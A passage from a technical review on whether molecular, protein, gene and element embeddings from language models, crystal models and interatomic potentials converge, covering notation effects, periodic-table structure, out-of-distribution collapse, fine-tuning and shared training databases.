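The clusters are weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose a model adds one fixed vector to the embedding of every SMILES string and a different one to the embedding of every systematic name. The two notations would form clusters far apart, but the distances between molecules could be the same in both. A neighbour score comparing the two sets would then be perfect, and so would CKA, because centring removes a fixed shift. The clusters show that the embeddings encode the notation, but not whether the models arrange the molecules differently within each cluster.

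Linear predictors provide better evidence, because a fixed shift wouldn't affect them. Raja and colleagues trained such predictors on embeddings from the 24th layer of Qwen3-4B to estimate molecular weight and two other properties. The predictors' accuracy depended on the notation, so the embeddings must differ by more than a shift. MolJSON gave the best results. Familiarity with the format can't be the reason, because MolJSON appeared in April 2026, after Qwen3-4B's release. CML, which also lists atoms and bonds, did worse on all three properties.

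The models' answers also varied with the notation. On questions about how many hydrogen bonds a molecule can form, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 0.30 with SMILES to 0.79 with CML, while GPT-5.4-Mini's rose from 0.81 to 0.98. The smaller gap for GPT-5.4-Mini, the stronger model, is consistent with better models depending less on notation, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Extra training on chemistry can make a model more dependent on the notation used for molecules. ChemDFM-R is a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained further on chemical data, probably mostly in SMILES. It matched molecules in SMILES with descriptions at an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.27 for the original model. But when Raja and colleagues asked it to write molecules in CML, MolJSON or InChI (another standard notation), it produced no valid ones.

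These results suggest a baseline for the 59-model study. Researchers could give one language model the same QM9 molecules as SMILES strings and as systematic names, then compute CKNNA between the two sets of embeddings. If that score were about as low as the score between the language model and a potential, notation alone could explain much of the gap between string models and potentials. If it were much higher, the gap would have to come from something else, such as the difference between predicting text and predicting energies.

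### Facts about a molecule without its structure

The protein test relied on names, so it matters whether a language model can get from a name to a structure. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tested this with ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Individual models correctly converted between 44.5 and 78.8 per cent of common names, such as quinine, into systematic names. For conversion into SMILES, the range was 29.4 to 56.6 per cent. Yet the models that reason before answering got about 90 per cent of questions about the properties of compounds right.

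A language model can thus contain many facts about a compound and still fail to write down its atoms and bonds. Those facts could be enough for the model to represent the compound as close to similar ones. For example, it might represent quinine as close to other malaria drugs because texts mention them together, and some of those drugs also have similar structures. Its agreement with a structure-based model would then come partly from what people use the compounds for.

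The test had only 30 questions across both kinds of conversion, and a SMILES string failed if even one mark for the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms was wrong. Newer models have since replaced all ten models tested and may do better.

QM9 avoids most of this problem. Its molecules come from a computer-generated list of possible structures, and few have a literature that a model could recall. When a language model's representations of these molecules match a potential's, the match has to come mainly from the string. The SMILES result is therefore better evidence of spontaneous alignment than the protein-name result, despite the doubts about shared characters and notation.

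### Genes described in words

*Does your model understand genes?* (Kan-Tor, Danziger and colleagues, 2024) compares gene embeddings from text models with those from expression models. The text models received a short summary of each gene from a public database. The expression models had learned from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. The team collected 312 known properties of genes, such as whether a gene controls other genes or where in the cell its protein is found, and trained a simple predictor for each property on each model's embeddings.

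Text models and protein language models did better on properties of the gene itself and on its role in controlling other genes. Expression models tended to do better on where in the body or the cell a gene is active, which makes sense because measurements from many kinds of cell contain direct evidence about location. The benchmark measures prediction, not alignment, but the different strengths suggest that descriptions and measurements give models partly different information about the same genes. If so, text models and expression models may group genes differently however capable both become.

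Kan-Tor and colleagues also included a baseline with no neural network, which represented each gene by how often each of 1,024 words occurred in its summary. On many tasks, the baseline did about as well as the large language models. Much of the useful information in the text embeddings was evidently already in the words the database's curators chose.

The protein comparison needs the same baseline. Researchers could count how often each word appears in Qwen3's summaries of the 1,024 proteins and measure how well the counts align with ESM-3. If the counts did nearly as well as Qwen3's embeddings, the agreement would come mostly from the vocabulary that biologists use for related proteins. If the embeddings did much better, particularly among proteins of one family, they would have to contain structural information that the words alone don't provide.

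## The chemical elements as a test case

The chemical elements are a useful test case because chemists have known since the nineteenth century which ones behave alike, and so which ones a good model should place near each other. For most molecules and proteins, nobody can say this in advance. There are fewer than 120 elements, and the periodic table puts those that behave alike in the same column, called a group. Researchers have computed element embeddings from formulas, crystal structures, energies and text, so they can check the embeddings against established chemistry as well as against each other.

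### How an element gets an embedding

The simplest method uses only the formulas of known compounds. *Atom2Vec* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to most of the roughly 60,000 inorganic compounds then in the Materials Project. For each element in a formula, it recorded the rest of the formula. Taking chlorine out of NaCl, for example, leaves NaX, where X marks the gap. It then counted how often each element fills each gap, so elements that fill the same gaps have similar counts.

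The halogens include fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. This table shows part of the count for thirteen real compounds, with oxygen for comparison.

| Pattern | Fluorine | Chlorine | Bromine | Iodine | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaX | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MgX₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NaXO₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MgX | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Na₂X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Chlorine and bromine have identical columns, so their cosine similarity is 1. Fluorine's similarity to chlorine is only 0.82, because sodium chlorate exists and sodium fluorate doesn't. Fluorine's similarity to oxygen is 0. Zhou and colleagues then compressed the full counts to 20 numbers per element. This step also makes elements similar when they never fill the same gap, as long as other elements fill the gaps that each of them fills.

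A second kind of embedding comes from geometry. In *Learning Atoms from Crystal Structure*, Vasylenko, Antypov and colleagues (2024) scored how closely the surroundings of each atom in experimentally studied crystals match each of 37 standard arrangements, such as a tetrahedron or an octahedron. Magnesium in magnesium oxide scores 1 for the octahedron and 0.5 for a pentagonal pyramid. An element's embedding is the average of these scores over all its atoms. Elements in the same group tend to have similar averages because they bond to similar numbers of neighbours at similar angles.

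Networks that predict energies learn element embeddings as a by-product. SchNet, described in *Learning representations of molecules and materials with atomistic neural networks* (Schütt, Tkatchenko and Müller, 2018), starts with random numbers for each element and adjusts them during training. MEGNet, described in *Graph Networks as a Universal Machine Learning Framework for Molecules and Crystals* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2018), learned 16 numbers per element from the formation energies of 60,000 crystals, which are their energies relative to the pure elements. If replacing chlorine with bromine changes the formation energy in a small and regular way, the network can use similar embeddings for the two elements and still predict the energies of both sets of crystals well.

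Text models represent an element using the words around its name. *Element similarity in high-dimensional materials representations* (Onwuli, Hegde and colleagues, 2023) compares embeddings including Mat2vec, which learned 200 numbers per word from over 3 million abstracts. Two elements end up close together if researchers write about them in similar terms, as they often do for elements in the same group of the periodic table.

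### Fifteen embeddings through one bottleneck

Rignanese (2026), in *How many dimensions does chemical identity need?*, tested how much of this information a model needs to predict formation energies. He gave each element $a$ a short list of numbers $\mathbf{z}_a$ and allowed the model to combine elements only through these lists. In the version that uses formulas alone, the model receives the average

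$$\boldsymbol{\mu}=\sum_a x_a\,\mathbf{z}_a ,$$

where $x_a$ is the fraction of atoms that belong to element $a$. For magnesium chloride, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is one third magnesium's list plus two thirds chlorine's. A polynomial of fixed degree turns $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ into an energy, with a simple correction proportional to the amount of each element. The fixed degree matters, because a flexible network could work out which elements are present even from a single number. In another version, the model also receives the positions of the atoms, with the elements compressed in the same way.

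Rignanese trained a model on the Alexandria database of DFT calculations, using 86 elements, and tested it on combinations of elements absent from training. With a million training structures, the error in formation energy was 39 millielectronvolts per atom when the model learned two numbers per element, 23 with four and 18 with eight. The error barely changed from eight to 16 numbers, then rose to 21 with 32. Four numbers per element therefore contain most of the information needed to predict formation energies, and eight to twelve contain nearly all of it.

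He then replaced the learned lists with fifteen published embeddings, each reduced to the few directions in which it varies most. He also measured how often an element's five nearest neighbours belong to its own family, using eight families such as halogens and d-block metals. The errors below come from his linear model, trained on 100,000 structures with atomic positions.

| Origin of the embedding | Neighbours in the same family | Error with 4 numbers (meV per atom) | Error with 8 numbers |
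|---|---|---|---|
| Tabulated properties (3 embeddings) | 74–75% | 159–177 | 112–130 |
| Scientific literature (3) | 38–65% | 216–287 | 151–217 |
| Models of crystal structures (5) | 52–74% | 148–209 | 110–166 |
| Interatomic potentials (4) | 48–72% | 172–195 | 110–143 |
| Position in the periodic table | 77% | 192 | 143 (7 numbers) |
| Learned for this task | 72% | 84 | 64 |
| Random numbers | 20% | 345 | 287 |

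All fifteen embeddings, including those from text, group elements by family better than chance. But how well an embedding does this is a poor guide to its usefulness. Position in the periodic table has the highest family score, since the table defines most of the families, yet its error with four numbers is more than twice that of the learned embeddings. Orb v2, an interatomic potential, has a family score of only 48 per cent, but with eight numbers it ties for the lowest error among the fifteen.

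The directions that dominate each embedding explain this. In Orb v2, a single direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. In each of the potentials Orb v2, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, the four strongest directions contain 53 to 61 per cent of the four-dimensional space that Rignanese's network learned, and the eight strongest contain 79 to 82 per cent. These potentials evidently encode the chemistry that matters for energies, but much of their variation comes from something else. A score based on distances in the full embedding could therefore understate what two potentials have in common.

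The literature embeddings contain the least of the learned space, with 38 to 62 per cent of it in their eight strongest directions. However, the test favours models trained on energies, and an embedding that does badly on it may be better for other purposes.

Two embeddings can also both have high family scores but different nearest neighbours for the same element. The set has 29 d-block metals, so if all five of a metal's nearest neighbours in each embedding were random picks from the other 28, the two embeddings would share only 18 per cent of them on average. Rignanese compared two of his own learned spaces, one from structures and one from formulas. They shared 59 per cent of the five nearest neighbours, compared with 6 per cent for random spaces. This agreement is strong given the different inputs, although both models learned from the same database.

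### Sulphur in text and in crystals

Text-based and crystal-based embeddings match well for some elements and badly for others. In *A non-orthogonal representation for materials based on chemical similarity*, Cerqueira, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an embedding from how often one element replaces another in known crystals. They compared the three nearest neighbours of sulphur, silicon and silver with those in the text-based embedding mat2vec.

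| Element | Nearest in text (mat2vec) | Nearest by substitution in crystals |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | nitrogen, oxygen, carbon | selenium, polonium, tellurium |
| Silicon | germanium, aluminium, iron | germanium, tin, gallium |
| Silver | gold, copper, palladium | gold, copper, palladium |

Selenium can often take sulphur's place in a crystal, while carbon usually can't. Abstracts probably mention sulphur with carbon, nitrogen and oxygen because the four occur together in fuels, pollutants and organic compounds. Silver, gold and copper replace one another in crystals and also appear in similar papers, so the two methods agree about them.

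Lithium and potassium, which belong to the same group, are another example. Onwuli and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.74 between them in an embedding built from tabulated properties. In mat2vec the similarity is −0.10, slightly lower than that between lithium and bismuth. Research on lithium batteries may explain the low value in mat2vec.

In *Semantic Embeddings of Chemical Elements for Enhanced Materials Inference and Discovery* (2025), Jia, Xian and colleagues trained a language model on 1.29 million abstracts about alloys. Its element embeddings were more scattered than those based on tabulated properties and departed from the regular pattern of the periodic table, but they were more useful for predicting alloy properties, with errors up to 23 per cent lower. Jia and colleagues note that the abstracts mention iron and nickel far more than rare elements, and that the embeddings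 reflect researchers' biases.

Text embeddings also did well in a test on crystals. Onwuli and colleagues predicted the structure of each of 100 two-element compounds from the most similar compound that differed in a single element. The two text embeddings were right for 80 and 81 per cent of compounds, compared with 73 per cent for MEGNet, 68 per cent for SkipAtom (which learned from crystal structures) and 58 per cent for random numbers. A geometric embedding by Vasylenko and colleagues later reached 86 per cent. With only 100 compounds, differences of a few points could be chance, and some embeddings may have been trained on structures in the test. Still, the result suggests that text embeddings are not just noisier versions of crystal embeddings. Each kind emphasises different similarities, and which ones help depends on the task.

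### Where the halogens agree and where they part

The halogens form a clear group in embeddings from formulas, geometry and energies. Zhou and colleagues found them in their own region, Vasylenko and colleagues found that they cluster by local geometry, and in MEGNet they are most similar to one another. They group together because each halogen atom is one electron short of a full outer shell, so all four form compounds such as NaX and MgX₂.

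Within the group, elements closer in size tend to have more similar representations. *Exploring chemical compound space with a graph-based recommender system* (2023) describes an embedding, based on which sites elements occupy in stable crystals, in which chlorine is closer to bromine than to iodine.

Fluorine is the halogen most likely to stand apart from the others. In Rignanese's four-dimensional space, oxygen's four nearest neighbours are fluorine, nitrogen, sulphur and hydrogen. Two of the main directions in this space follow electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons) and atomic size, and fluorine and oxygen are both small and strongly electronegative. In the formula example above, however, fluorine and oxygen had nothing in common, because they bond to different numbers of sodium and magnesium atoms. When Rignanese used eight dimensions and removed the directions for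 electronegativity and size, the halogens formed a separate cluster. Whether fluorine looks more like oxygen or chlorine therefore depends partly on which directions an embedding includes and how heavily it weights them.

Iodine also differs from the others in that one of the four learned directions places it with antimony, tellurium and bismuth, heavy elements from neighbouring groups.

Calculations at extreme pressure support treating fluorine as different from the other halogens. *Prediction of Chlorine and Fluorine Crystal Structures at High Pressure* (2020) predicts that solid chlorine passes through the same sequence of structures as iodine, with transitions at 133 and 330 gigapascals rather than iodine's 45 and 55, and that fluorine follows a different sequence. These results are a separate check on the chemistry because they concern the pure elements, whereas the embeddings come mostly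 from compounds.

The family score depends very little on how an embedding places the halogens. The set has only four, so at most three of a halogen's five neighbours can be halogens. Even if an embedding scattered all four from one another, its average score over 86 elements would fall by less than three percentage points. The published scores for text embeddings therefore can't show whether they place fluorine as crystal embeddings do. It would be easy to compare the halogens' neighbours directly.

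### Learning the periodic table with and without a description of it

Language models contain periodic structure. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied how Llama models represent the first 50 elements. They fitted a spiral to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, with an element's group as the angle and its atomic number as the height. For each element in turn, they predicted the activity from the spiral and the activity for the other elements, then inserted the prediction into the network. The model then gave an atomic number within 2 of the correct one more than 70 per cent of the time. Spirals with shuffled positions worked poorly, so the model's answers depend on an arrangement of this kind.

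But the training text describes that arrangement. Lei and Cooper chose the elements partly because they occur often in training data. Web pages state that chlorine is a halogen with atomic number 17, and many reproduce the whole table. A model that has learned these statements could arrange the elements by group without inferring anything from how the elements behave. *Element2Vec* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) embedded the elements' Wikipedia pages, which name each element's family. Even so, embedding a whole page at once separated the families less cleanly than combining eight embeddings that each focused on one topic, such as chemical or thermal properties. Mat2vec's training text describes the groups less directly. Abstracts rarely reproduce the table, but they do use words such as "halide" that chemists apply to one group.

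SchNet and MEGNet had no such descriptions. Their input identifies fluorine and chlorine only as elements 9 and 17, so the models must have learned the similarity between them from the crystals and their energies. Rignanese provides further evidence with a linear model that started from random numbers. The linear model's four-dimensional space overlapped with that of his network by 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance is 0.05. The network had started from substitution statistics, so agreement between repeated runs of it would have been less informative.

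The most convincing evidence comes from elements that don't behave as their place in the periodic table suggests. Europium and ytterbium are lanthanides, but they often lose two electrons, while most lanthanides lose three. Chen and colleagues found that MEGNet places them closer to calcium's group, and Rignanese also found them separated from the other lanthanides. A model that had only copied the table's layout would group them with the other lanthanides, although a language model could have learned this exception from text.

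Many studies of crystals judge element groups from two-dimensional maps, where elements that look close may be far apart in the full embedding. *UNATE* (2026), which describes embeddings learned from crystals without labels, is one example. In an earlier analysis of SchNet, *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks* (2018), such a map captured only about 20 per cent of the variation.

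The choice of compounds can also carry human knowledge into the data. Chemists look for new materials by replacing an element in a known crystal with a similar one. *Space Group Informed Transformer for Crystalline Materials Generation* (2024) notes that its learned element similarities closely resemble an earlier map of substitutions, which researchers have used to find new materials. If a database includes many crystals proposed by such swaps, a model that learns only which crystals are listed will partly recover the substitution rule. A model that learns from energies is less prone to this, because a calculation can show that a proposed swap is unfavourable. The geometric embedding uses no hypothetical crystals, though chemists still chose which compounds to make.

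Even the energy-based arrangement depends partly on how the training data were calculated. Rignanese reused the four numbers per element that his network had learned from PBE energies to predict energies from another functional, SCAN. With 10,000 training structures, the error was 125 millielectronvolts per atom when he kept the numbers fixed and 89 when the network learned new ones for SCAN. Some of what the network had learned about the elements was therefore specific to PBE, or to the crystal geometries calculated with it.

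## What happens on unfamiliar kinds of matter

Rignanese's element embeddings lost accuracy when he moved them from one DFT functional to another. Edamadaka and colleagues tried a larger change by giving large molecules to potentials trained mostly on inorganic crystals. Nearly all the potentials predicted badly but still agreed with each other. If they had learned a universal representation of matter, the ones that were accurate on familiar materials should have stayed accurate and kept agreeing.

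### From crystals to large molecules

The familiar inputs were 50,000 crystals from OMat24. Of the 34 potentials, 15 were trained on OMat24 and another 15 on similar collections of inorganic crystals. The unfamiliar inputs were 50,000 molecular structures from OMol25.

To check that the molecules were unfamiliar, the team mapped the embeddings in two dimensions. The OMol25 structures lay far outside the cluster of crystals, and an Orb V3 potential made larger energy errors on them. Some of that error may arise because OMol25's energies were calculated with a different functional than the energies used to train Orb V3.

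The molecules were familiar to some of the potentials. Both versions of UMA trained on OMol25, and the team used UMA's setting for molecules in this test. The training data of MACE-OFF and PET-MAD also included organic molecules.

| | OMat24 crystals | OMol25 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Information imbalance between models | Often high | Mostly near 0 |
| Agreement on near neighbours (CKNNA) | Higher | Lower |
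| Agreement on all distances (distance correlation) | Lower | Higher |
| Models group mainly by | Training data | Architecture |

Weak potentials disagreed with one another on the crystals, which Edamadaka and colleagues take to mean that each had settled into its own local optimum. A simpler explanation for some of this disagreement may be that OMat24 contains many crystals far from equilibrium, while the training data for half of the crystal-trained potentials included few or none. For those potentials, the test of familiar materials therefore included some unfamiliar ones.

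On the molecules, the team reports that nearly all the potentials collapse to a shared representation that lacks information needed to predict energies. Models with the same architecture have the most similar representations, regardless of their training data. This is plausible, because when a network's training hasn't covered a kind of matter, its response depends more on how its architecture combines information from neighbouring atoms.

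### How models can agree and still be wrong

The fall in agreement on neighbours is compatible with the nearly identical content indicated by information imbalance. Information imbalance depends on how far down model B's list of neighbours each structure's nearest neighbour in model A appears. Among 50,000 structures, a neighbour that drops from 1st to 500th place barely changes this measure, but it is no longer in the list of 25 that CKNNA uses.

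Here are two invented pairs of models, each compared on 50,000 structures.

| What the two models agree on | Neighbours in common, k = 25 | Information imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Every neighbour of half the structures, and nothing about the other half | 50% | 0.5 |
| Which of 50 equal groups each structure belongs to, but not the order inside a group | 2.5% | 0.02 |

In the pair of models that agrees only on groups, a structure's nearest neighbour in one model has an average rank of 500 in the other, so the imbalance is $2\times500/50{,}000=0.02$. These two models share far fewer neighbours than the other pair does, but they appear to carry almost identical information. Sample size can't explain why neighbour agreement fell on OMol25, since both samples had 50,000 structures.

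Models that agree in this coarse way can all make large errors. Dimethyl ether has the same atoms as ethanol but about half an electronvolt more energy. Two potentials that represented only composition would give both molecules the same embedding and so the same energy. If both potentials predicted the average of the two true energies, they would agree perfectly, but each would be wrong by about a quarter of an electronvolt for each molecule. That error is about six times the rough target that UMA's developers list.

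### Whether the information is really missing

Low imbalance shows that two models carry similar information, but not how much. Perfect potentials could also have an imbalance near 0 with one another. The claim that information is missing is therefore based on the large energy errors. Other results from the same study fit that claim less well.

The intrinsic dimension of the potentials' embeddings was about as high for OMol25 as for OMat24. It should have been lower for OMol25 if the potentials had lost most distinctions between molecules. "Collapse" can therefore mean only that the models became alike, not that each one compressed its embeddings of the molecules into a few dimensions.

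Edamadaka and colleagues treat QM9's small molecules as unfamiliar too, yet models trained on different datasets often encoded unrelated information about them. Unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't make potentials agree. Something else about OMol25 must contribute, and the size and variety of its molecules are obvious candidates.

Size matters because the team averaged over atoms, so each embedding combines a part set by composition with the average of the atoms' departures from what is typical for their elements. If the departures of different atoms are unrelated and have a typical size $\sigma$, their average over $N$ atoms has a typical size of

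$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

This is a quarter of $\sigma$ for a crystal described by 16 atoms and a twelfth for a molecule of 144. Composition therefore makes up a larger share of a big molecule's embedding, even in a potential that represents every atom correctly. Composition also varies much more in OMol25 than in QM9. Two potentials could then agree on the broad arrangement of the molecules, which follows composition, but disagree about the closest neighbours, which depend on the small remainder of the embedding. The team found this pattern, but it could arise without any failure in the potentials.

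Some evidence suggests that averaging hides differences between models. Chorna and colleagues mapped a varied collection of structures using four potentials. Maps based only on the average of each structure's atomic embeddings looked loosely alike. When the researchers added seven statistics describing how much and in what way the atoms differ from one another, the maps from three of the four potentials showed almost no resemblance to each other.

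On organic structures, a linear map rebuilt MACE-OFF's embeddings from those of a MACE potential trained on crystals with an error of 0.02, where 1 is no better than guessing the average. The error in the other direction was 0.36. The crystal-trained model therefore contained nearly everything that MACE-OFF encodes about these atoms, despite learning from a different kind of matter. The task may have been easy if most of the variation in MACE-OFF's embeddings comes from differences between elements, and OMol25 contains harder cases. Still, a potential whose embeddings contain the necessary information could predict molecular energies badly because its last step was never fitted to molecules.

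Researchers could test this by freezing each potential and training a simple predictor of OMol25 energies on its embeddings. If the predictor did well, the embeddings contained the information. UMA offers another check, because it trained on these molecules. If UMA's embeddings are as close to those of the crystal-trained potentials as the crystal-trained potentials' embeddings are to each other, closeness doesn't indicate missing information. Edamadaka and colleagues include UMA in their grid of scores but don't discuss its position.

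### Collapse caused by fine-tuning

Researchers also use "collapse" for a different problem that arises in *fine-tuning*, when they continue a model's training on a small, specialised dataset. There, a single model loses distinctions it used to make, whereas the collapse in the OMol25 test was a similarity between models that nobody had changed.

Li and Walsh fine-tuned a MACE potential on extra copper data and tracked its embeddings of gold, which the new data did not contain. The gold embeddings shrank towards zero, and the model then predicted that two gold atoms repel each other at distances where they should attract. This is probably because copper and gold share most of the network's parameters. Fitting copper changes those parameters, and because the new data contain no gold, training does not penalise errors on gold.

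Li and Walsh avoided the problem with multi-head fine-tuning, in which one network has separate output parts for the old and new tasks. The gold embeddings stayed near their original positions, and the predictions for copper still improved.

*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm this kind of collapse does. The team started from DPA-3.1, a potential trained on 31 datasets, and fine-tuned it to predict eight properties of QM9 molecules. The unfamiliar test molecules had rare, mostly extreme values of the property being predicted. The team compared each method with training the same network from scratch.

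| Method | Improvement on familiar molecules | Improvement on unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Training only a new output part | −37% | 7.8% |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 17.3% | 17.1% |

In multi-task fine-tuning, the network continues training to predict energies and forces while it learns the new property. After ordinary fine-tuning, the embeddings of nitrogen and oxygen atoms began to mix, and a measure of overlap between the clusters of atoms rose to 6.2 times its original value, compared with 1.3 times after multi-task fine-tuning.

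Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results on unfamiliar molecules to this loss of structure. But in one of their controls, they applied the multi-task method to a network with random starting weights, which had no earlier representation to protect, and it still beat ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar molecules. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the additional energies and forces themselves.

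Fine-tuning doesn't always do visible damage. Chorna and colleagues fine-tuned PET-MAD in four ways on lithium thiophosphate, a battery material, and could rebuild the original embeddings almost perfectly from each fine-tuned model. But they measured this on the same material they had used for fine-tuning, whereas Li and Walsh found the damage in an element missing from the fine-tuning data.

### New combinations of known fragments

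Large molecules differ from crystals in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference causes a failure. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a much smaller change. Every fragment of a test molecule also occurs in the training molecules, and only the combination or the length is new.

The table shows average force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. In each cell, the first number is for new shapes of the training molecules and the second is for the test molecules.

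| Training molecules | Test molecules | MACE, trained from scratch | MACE-MP-0 Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short alkanes (2–6 carbons) | Longer alkanes (7–13 carbons) | 3 → 6 | 5 → 9 |
| Mainly alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids | 5 → 89 | 10 → 65 |
| Molecules with one acid group | Molecules with two acid groups | 5 → 39 | 8 → 32 |
| Molecules with two amine groups or two acid groups | Amino acids, with one of each | 5 → 13 | 10 → 20 |
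| Molecules with one acid group | Alcohols and aldehydes | 5 → 189 | 8 → 75 |

An acid group has an OH group, as in an alcohol, and a double-bonded oxygen, as in an aldehyde, on the same carbon. MACE learned the two parts separately, but its errors were 19 times larger when they were combined. It did even worse in the opposite direction, when it learned them together and was tested on them separately. The two parts affect each other chemically, so part of the test involves new chemistry.

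Earlier training on a large collection of crystals helped in some tasks but did not close the gap. Fine-tuning the medium-sized MACE-MP-0 cut its error from 162 to 16 on the alcohols, aldehydes and related molecules used for training, but its error on the acids rose slightly, from 139 to 145.

Nourollah and colleagues think the errors were similar before fine-tuning because the model's original training was broad enough to cover both kinds of molecule. That seems doubtful, because MACE-MP-0 was trained on MPtrj, which contains mostly inorganic crystals. The errors may have been similar because both kinds of molecule differed about equally from the training data.

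The average error also doesn't show where in a molecule a model fails. Nourollah and colleagues mapped the errors of six models atom by atom for octanedioic acid, a chain of eight carbons with an acid group at each end. MACE and EquiformerV2 predicted the forces along the carbon chain well and failed mainly at the oxygens, including those in the acid group that resembled the training examples. The errors of NequIP and PaiNN were spread over most of the molecule. All six models predicted forces that pointed in nearly the right direction but had the wrong strength.

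A localised error suggests that a model represents most of the molecule adequately but fails in one kind of surroundings. A spread-out error is harder to interpret. NequIP and PaiNN already had raised errors along the chain of octanoic acid, a training molecule, so the new combination can't be the only cause.

Within each task, all the models trained from scratch learned from the same molecules, so differences between their errors must come from their design or training method. This is compatible with the grouping by architecture on OMol25. The differences also show that models can fail on the same molecule in different ways. Nourollah and colleagues compared forces, not embeddings, so the models' averaged embeddings may have been alike even though their errors differed.

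### Universality and broader training data

If the collapse on OMol25 is real, agreement between potentials is evidence that they have learned the same things about matter only where they are also accurate. Edamadaka and colleagues accept this, calling current materials models "not yet foundational" and proposing that a model should count as foundational only if it performs well and aligns with other models that perform well. If composition and averaging explain the agreement, it is even weaker evidence of a universal representation, because counting the atoms of each element would produce much of it.

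Their remedy is more diverse training data, like UMA's. The OMol25 test can't show that this works, because those molecules are familiar to UMA. The fragment benchmark has a similar limitation, because UMA's training data from OMol25 probably included many carboxylic acids. After brief fine-tuning, UMA's force error was 57 on the carboxylic acids and 60 on the training molecules, so it was no higher on the acids. Longer fine-tuning reduced the error on the training molecules to 15 but raised it on the acids to 66.

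Broad training also hasn't given UMA a single representation. UMA mixes several sets of parameters in different proportions for each of its five training collections. Chorna and colleagues ran UMA on the same atoms under each of the five settings and tried to rebuild the embeddings from one setting using those from another. The average error was 0.49 when they started from the inorganic crystal setting, and higher when they used the other settings to rebuild the inorganic crystal embeddings. Four MACE models trained separately on different data had an average error of only 0.31. DPA-3.1 also learned from many collections, but it shares most of its parameters across them, and its embeddings were about as consistent as those of the MACE models. Whether broad data leads to one representation or several therefore depends on the model's design.

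More training data helps with only some of these gaps. Nourollah and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with additional training molecules. When the training set included long chains with a different chemical group attached, nearly all the models handled long chains well. In the other task, they added amides, which combine a double-bonded oxygen with a nitrogen group, much as acids combine one with an OH group. The models learned about amides but not how groups combine, and they still failed on acids.

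Training on data about the wrong kind of matter can make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' multi-task method worked on QM9 when the additional energies and forces came from organic molecules. When they came from OMat24's crystals instead, errors on unfamiliar molecules rose by 20 per cent on average across three properties, which made the method worse than ordinary fine-tuning. However, *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials With Physics-Informed Pretraining* (2026) notes that it may be impossible to match the training data to every arrangement of atoms that a simulation reaches.

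Researchers could test whether broader training data helps by training the same model design twice, once on crystals alone and once on crystals and organic molecules, with metal complexes left out of both training sets. If the model trained on both predicted the energies of metal complexes much better, and its embeddings separated complexes with the same composition but different structures, the broader data would have improved its representation of unfamiliar matter.

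## Shared databases, approximations and architectures as rival explanations

Broader training data could make potentials more accurate on unfamiliar matter, but it could also make their agreement harder to interpret, because developers draw on the same few databases. Two models may represent molecules similarly because they were trained on the same molecules, because their training labels contain the same errors, or because their architectures process any input in similar ways. In each case, they could agree without having learned a structure that belongs to matter itself.

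### Where the training data come from

| Models | Main sources | What decides which entries exist |
|---|---|---|
| MoLFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT | PubChem, ZINC | Which compounds chemists make, patent or sell |
| MACE-MP, CHGNet | Materials Project | Which crystals are known, plus variants proposed by researchers |
| UMA and other potentials trained on OMat24 | Alexandria | Which elements researchers swap into known crystal types |
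| ESM-2, ESM C | UniRef and similar collections | Which organisms biologists sequence |
| ProteinMPNN, ESM-IF1 | Protein Data Bank | Which proteins crystallise or suit other imaging methods |
| General language models | Web text | What people write about, including pages copied from the databases above |

PubChem collects records from laboratories, patents, journals and suppliers, and ZINC lists compounds that researchers can buy. Chemists tend to make molecules that are easy to synthesise or similar to known drugs, so both databases contain many variations on the same ring systems. The specialised string models in the 59-model study all learned from one or both databases, so their agreement is weak evidence about chemistry. However, QM9, the collection used to compare them, has a different origin, because its molecules are computer-generated.

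The crystal databases are built from one another. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset made by distorting crystals from Alexandria, which includes many hypothetical materials. OMat24's mix of elements closely matches that of Alexandria and MPtrj, and it contains a disproportionate number of oxides because open databases do. It also overlapped with WBM, a test collection that other researchers had made by swapping elements in Materials Project compounds. About 5.4 million of OMat24's 118 million structures, or 4.5 per cent, had the same crystal type as a WBM structure, and the team removed them from the training data.

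Li and Walsh describe MPtrj and OMat24 as non-overlapping. Even if the two datasets share no structures, they reflect many of the same choices about which elements to combine and in what patterns.

Potentials have become more accurate while their training data have become more alike, and a study of published models can't easily separate the two trends. Barroso-Luque and colleagues report that all the top models on Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of materials models, have adopted the OMat24 dataset since its release.

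Some molecular collections have much less in common. In *ATOM-JEPA*, Petersen, Tirsgaard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 19 million molecules from the Uni-Mol collection to predict the embedding of one part of a molecule from the rest, without using any energies. They then fine-tuned it on ExpansionRx, a set of measurements relevant to drug development. Only one molecule had the same scaffold (its ring systems and the links between them) in both collections. The network was still the best, or statistically tied with the best, on all nine properties tested. Its initial training was evidently useful for scaffolds outside Uni-Mol, although the fine-tuning also gave it examples from ExpansionRx.

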